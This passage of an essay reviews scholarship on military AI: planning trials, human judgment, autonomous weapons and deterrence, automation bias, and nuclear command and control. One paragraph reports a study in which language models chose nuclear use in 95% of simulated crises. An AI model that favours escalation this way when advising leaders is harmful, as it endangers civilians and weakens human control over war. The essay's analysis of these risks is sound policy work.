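| AI system | under 1 minute | 97% |
| Human planners | about 19 minutes | 48% |

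"Viable" meant roughly that a plan could work given limits such as fuel and the mix of forces. Donovan had failed on this kind of limit. Preparation probably explains part of the difference. At Nellis, a single vendor had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written material before the software received the problem. Richards and Arrington acknowledge this and add that the exercise was a two-week sprint. One operator called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish.

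The Nellis figures therefore support AI in planning when someone has put the data in order. A headquarters under attack may have no time to do that, and a plan that stays within every limit on fuel and aircraft can still be the one the enemy wants. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) argues that tests of language models are poorly suited to military planning because planning problems rarely have a single correct answer. Simulated crises come closer to testing a model against a thinking opponent. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) cites studies in which leading models generated strategic responses and weighed the risk of escalation. But a simulation does not show whether real commanders would have reacted as the models did.

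Armed forces are already adopting AI without waiting for better trials. In June 2026, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which continuously scans intelligence and turns it into options within seconds but leaves the choice of targets to people. Richards and Arrington want headquarters to shrink the sections that produce information and largely keep those that coordinate it and answer for it. They warn against cutting too many people, because spare staff keep a headquarters working when a network link fails or a section chief is lost. They propose testing the idea in one headquarters first, which seems sensible after only a two-week exercise.

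### Judgment and responsibility

Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay take a middle position in *Artificial intelligence in war* (Brookings, 2020). They argue that AI lowers the cost of prediction. When the cost of something falls, whatever people use with it tends to become more valuable, and in war that is human judgment about what matters and which mistakes are tolerable. Software might estimate a 90% chance that a truck carries soldiers and not refugees, but someone has to judge whether 90% is enough to fire. They expect enemies to attack that judgment with disinformation and moral controversy, and to corrupt the data AI systems learn from, which could make wars longer and less decisive. Their argument fits the Nellis result, where the software produced plans quickly but people still had to finish them. It assumes that machines will remain poor at judgment, and nobody knows how long that will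 be true.

Many defenses of human command assume that some human abilities are beyond machines. In War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, the logic of pairing people with AI begins with the claim that humans have decision-making abilities that machines "cannot and will not replicate". The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores within eight months makes it risky to base policy on predictions of what machines will not do.

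The firmer arguments for human command don't depend on what machines can infer. One is responsibility. A commander holds legal authority and can face a court-martial, and better software doesn't change that. Someone also has to decide what the fighting is for before a machine can pursue it. But keeping a person in charge takes time, and Payne warned in 2015 that pausing for guidance is a poor strategy against an enemy whose machines don't pause.

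## Whether autonomous weapons weaken deterrence

If waiting for human approval loses battles, governments have a reason to let weapons act without it. A crisis between two such governments could become a war neither wanted. Most of the journal's early work on this danger is in its 2019 special issue on emerging technology and strategic stability (volume 42, issue 6), which Todd Sechser, Neil Narang and Caitlin Talmadge edited.

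The editors describe strategic stability as a condition in which neither side has a reason to start an arms race in peacetime, strike first in a crisis, or escalate during a war. Crisis instability means that each side has reason to strike first because it fears the other will. Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, intended or not. A country escalates if it bombs the enemy's capital after weeks of border fighting, or if it sinks a neutral ship by mistake.

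Grauer (2020), in *Article Review 137*, welcomes the issue as a reply to the gloomiest forecasts about new weapons. He also complains that the contributors define strategic stability differently and mostly study one technology at a time. Both criticisms are fair because a weapon that starts no arms race may still encourage a first strike, and armed forces will use these technologies together.

### Speed and the first strike

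Michael Horowitz's article in the issue concentrates on two features of autonomous weapons: they can act faster than weapons that need a person's approval, and they leave people less control over what happens in battle. He adds that nobody knows how well they will perform, and that a government can't see how its rival has programmed them. Satellites can count tanks, but they can't distinguish two drones that differ only in whether the software waits for permission to fire.

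Uncertainty about autonomous weapons makes arms control harder, because governments can't easily write binding limits on a technology they don't yet understand. It could also start an arms race if fear of what a rival is building outweighs officers' reluctance to use weapons they don't trust. According to Grauer, Horowitz expects little disruption in the short term and is less sure about the long term.

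Speed could also encourage a first strike. Suppose two countries, each with 100 warships, face each other in a crisis. The table gives invented losses for a country that strikes first and for one that waits until it is attacked. If neither attacks, neither loses anything.

| Weapons on both sides | Ships lost by striking first | Ships lost by waiting, if the enemy attacks | Striking first saves ships if the chance of an enemy attack is above |
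|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 20 | 80 | 25% |
| Fast | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Fast but unreliable | 50 | 100 | 50% |

Fast weapons make a first strike attractive even when a country has much less reason to suspect an attack. Each country knows this is also true of the other, so it has more reason to expect one. The last row shows why Horowitz limits his claim. Leaders may hold back if they doubt their own weapons or don't know how the enemy's will respond. But some of that restraint is probably temporary, since armies lose their doubts about weapons that keep working.

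Horowitz applies the same two features to escalation during a war. The Cuban missile crisis shows how human control can prevent escalation. On 27 October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's permission. American leaders had planned to attack a missile site if this happened, and a machine programmed to carry out that plan would have attacked. President Kennedy held off, and the two governments reached a settlement the next day.

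### Dependence on networks

In *The Capability/Vulnerability Paradox and Military Revolutions* (2019), Jacquelyn Schneider argues that the networks behind the weapons create a reason to strike first. Digital systems make armed forces stronger, but forces that depend on them are vulnerable when the systems fail. For example, if an air force sent all its targeting data through two ground stations, the enemy would be tempted to destroy the stations in a crisis, and the air force would be tempted to attack before it lost them. The Washington think tank CNAS described the paradox in 2016 and asked whether the United States should accept this danger or settle for a less capable military.

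Schneider expects crises to be more stable when both sides rely on dispersed networks that can survive an attack. Autonomous weapons could therefore make crises more or less stable, depending on how armed forces build their systems. A drone that finds targets with onboard software can keep working when the enemy jams its radio link, but a fleet that needs daily updates from one data center gives the enemy an obvious target.

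### Technology or politics?

Talmadge doubts that technology usually drives escalation. In *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019), she examines three Cold War cases involving nuclear weapons, precision targeting and attacks on command systems. She concludes that technology is sometimes necessary for escalation but rarely sufficient. Leaders usually have political or military reasons to escalate, and technology may help them do it or speed it up.

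In one case, MC 48, the strategy NATO adopted in 1954, threatened massive nuclear retaliation when the technology for carrying it out was still rudimentary. According to South Asian Voices' *The People Behind the Guns*, policymakers became more cautious as the technology improved. If technology had been driving the threats, they should have grown with it.

MC 48 is good evidence about deliberate threats, but weaker evidence about Horowitz's and Schneider's fear that leaders will escalate because they have no time to find out what is happening. No machine in Talmadge's cases could choose targets as an autonomous weapon does. And a technology can be worth controlling even if it is rarely enough to cause escalation by itself.

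South Asian Voices finds support for Talmadge in the India-Pakistan conflict. In 2019, India launched airstrikes inside Pakistan without the Rafale fighters that its prime minister later said he had missed. But the two countries share a border and deeply mistrust each other, so a weapon that appears to reward striking first may be more dangerous there than it was between Washington and Moscow.

### Cheap threats

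Deterrence requires threats that the other side believes. Many scholars hold that costly signals are more convincing, because a government that is bluffing is less likely to send them. Moving 50,000 soldiers to a border, for example, is expensive and puts them at risk. Sending machines instead reduces the expense and the risk. *Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats* points to fewer lives lost, lower spending and less political damage to leaders who choose to fight. A threat to send drones might therefore reveal little about how far a government is willing to go.

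Amy Zegart took the opposite view in *Cheap Fights, Credible Threats* (2020). A government that can fight cheaply can keep fighting for a long time, so its opponent can't count on outlasting it. The near certainty of a precise strike may also change how an opponent thinks. Between 2015 and 2017, Zegart surveyed 259 foreign military officers attending the National Defense University and the Naval War College in the United States. She found that costly signals were less credible than theorists had assumed, and that drones could show resolve in new ways.

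The officers were experienced, but they were not a random sample, and presidents and prime ministers might judge threats differently. In Stanford News' *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, Zegart also describes a situation in which only the side making the threat has armed drones, so its target loses far more in a fight. In Ukraine both sides have them, and neither gave in during the first four years of the full-scale war.

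In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing about 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The absence of a pilot probably helped prevent escalation, but it may also have made Iran more willing to shoot the drone down.

People controlled both the drones Zegart discusses and the one Iran shot down. With a weapon that chooses its own targets, an opponent may be unable to tell whether a strike was a warning, a software error or the start of a larger attack. Much of the disagreement about deterrence depends on how opponents would interpret such a strike. Governments could still send clear signals with autonomous weapons if opponents hold them responsible for everything their machines do, but both threats and apologies become harder to believe when a government can plausibly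 blame a malfunction.

Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, considers what happens as machines replace people in combat. If fewer people die in combat, governments may fight more often. But a government that loses only machines has less reason to make concessions, so its enemy may attack civilians to pressure it. Russia's nightly drone raids on Ukrainian cities are only weak evidence for this mechanism, because soldiers are still dying in large numbers at the front. Air forces also bombed cities heavily in the Second World War, long before machines could replace soldiers in battle.

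### AI in nuclear decisions

In his 2022 article, James Johnson argues that even software that only advises leaders will be destabilizing if defense planners treat it as a cure for human error and let it replace critical thinking, empathy and intuition. He also warns that outsiders could use deepfakes and fake news to make a government exaggerate a threat.

In the best-known case of human judgment overruling a machine, the Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American nuclear attack in 1983, but Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly reported a malfunction. The system didn't use machine learning. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) fears that a future officer in Petrov's position might trust a better machine too much. He calls this automation bias, which means letting a machine make judgments that people are better placed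 to make.

Experiments by the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues support the concern. People doing a monitoring task with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. They missed events the aid didn't point out and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and fully reliable instruments. The officers who nearly lost a Pacific war game because "the machine said it was okay" made a similar mistake.

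A language model's advice may also favor escalation. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), language models in a King's College London study resorted to nuclear weapons 95% of the time in simulated crises. These were only simulations, but the result is a reason to worry about letting a model draft a leader's options.

On the other hand, faster detection of missile launches could give leaders more time to think. Automation can also strengthen deterrence. In most accounts, the Soviet Perimeter system would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff didn't respond. An enemy then couldn't prevent retaliation by killing the leadership, and Soviet leaders had less reason to launch their missiles on a doubtful warning. But an error in the system could have given launch authority to the wrong people.

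### What Horowitz changed

Horowitz's 2019 article was about battlefield weapons. His 2026 article, in the *Texas National Security Review*, is mainly about nuclear forces and gives much more weight to what people believe about machines. He still worries about speed. If AI makes conventional war faster, a government may fear losing before it can make a considered decision. It might then prepare to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, or authorize commanders in advance to launch them.

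He now expects the danger to change as people gain experience with a technology:

- **Automation bias.** At first, users trust the machine too much. False confidence in the Patriot missile system's ability to tell friend from foe contributed to friendly-fire deaths in 2003.
- **Trust gap.** After disappointments, users trust an improved machine too little. In the American Civil War, Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles when better ones were available. Today, officers might ignore software that could have exposed a false warning.
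- **Calibration.** With more experience, users' expectations come close to what the machine can do.

The danger to stability is greatest in the automation bias stage, so training is especially important there. The model's weakness is that an army that trusts its software too much will usually believe its trust is justified. Horowitz acknowledges that there is no good evidence yet on how AI affects nuclear stability, so the stages are more useful as a warning than as a forecast.

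His other main argument, which is easier to test, is that governments will take fewer risks with AI if they are confident in their second-strike capability, meaning their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. He uses this to argue that most leaders won't give up control for speed, because they want to decide for themselves when to escalate and their armed forces want weapons that work. The United States, for instance, chose not to make an uncrewed nuclear version of its B-21 bomber. North Korea or Pakistan might be more tempted to give up control.

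Russia fits this argument less well. It has been developing Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo, although it already has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals. Horowitz suggests that Russia relies more on nuclear weapons because its conventional forces are weaker than America's. That may be true, but it differs from doubting that its arsenal would survive a first strike. He also thinks autocrats may like automation because it reduces their dependence on soldiers who might disobey, which could apply to Russia.

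AI could weaken confidence in a second strike by helping to track mobile missile launchers and submarines. Horowitz thinks this will be hard because a launcher may move before a missile reaches it, and underwater drones have little power and limited communications. These limits seem to hold up better than his examples of uncertainty about AI, such as a 2017 survey in which AI researchers expected, on average, that an algorithm capable of mathematical research was about 45 years away. Nine years later, the mathematician Terence Tao was analyzing a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Anthropic's model Fable had helped to find. Faster progress in software does not by itself produce better batteries, but it makes any forecast that depends on slow AI progress unreliable.

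Horowitz deliberately leaves out general AI and considers only systems built for particular tasks. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have made a much larger claim, suggesting that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, could make a disarming strike possible. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats this as an example of the hype around military AI.

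### Agreements on human control

Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, examine five technologies that could affect deterrence between major powers. Nelson (2025), in *Ceci N'Est Pas Une Nuke*, is more optimistic than Horowitz was in 2019. She finds that autonomous weapons, armed drones, cyber weapons and hypersonic gliders could all contribute to stability, especially if they spread widely and arms control limits the qualities of weapons more than their number. Limiting qualities is a sensible aim, but the most important quality of autonomous weapons is in their software, which inspectors would find hardest to check.

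So far, governments have mostly made promises about nuclear launch. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons. Britain and France have made similar commitments. Horowitz does not list Russia, which inherited the Soviet Perimeter system, among the countries that have made them.

In CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp called for broad international agreement. They argued that AI could improve early warning and make retaliatory forces more resilient, provided people kept exercising their own judgment. Their *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) still calls for more work on human control and describes China's commitment as a valuable first step. It adds that the Pentagon is using AI for planning and intelligence, including in operations in Iran, while its use in nuclear forces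 is "clearly taking a back seat", though work there continues in areas such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems.

Johnson's concern about advice remains even with a promise that a person will make the final decision. According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the US Air Force alone has more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and many other military networks feed into the nuclear enterprise. AI in any of these could affect what a president sees before deciding.

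For conventional forces, Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modeled on the American-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. Governments would share information about the systems they deploy, so that a rival would be less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. He also favors a shared commitment to human control of nuclear launches, but recognizes that countries unsure of their ability to retaliate, which by his argument have the most reason to automate, may refuse to sign.
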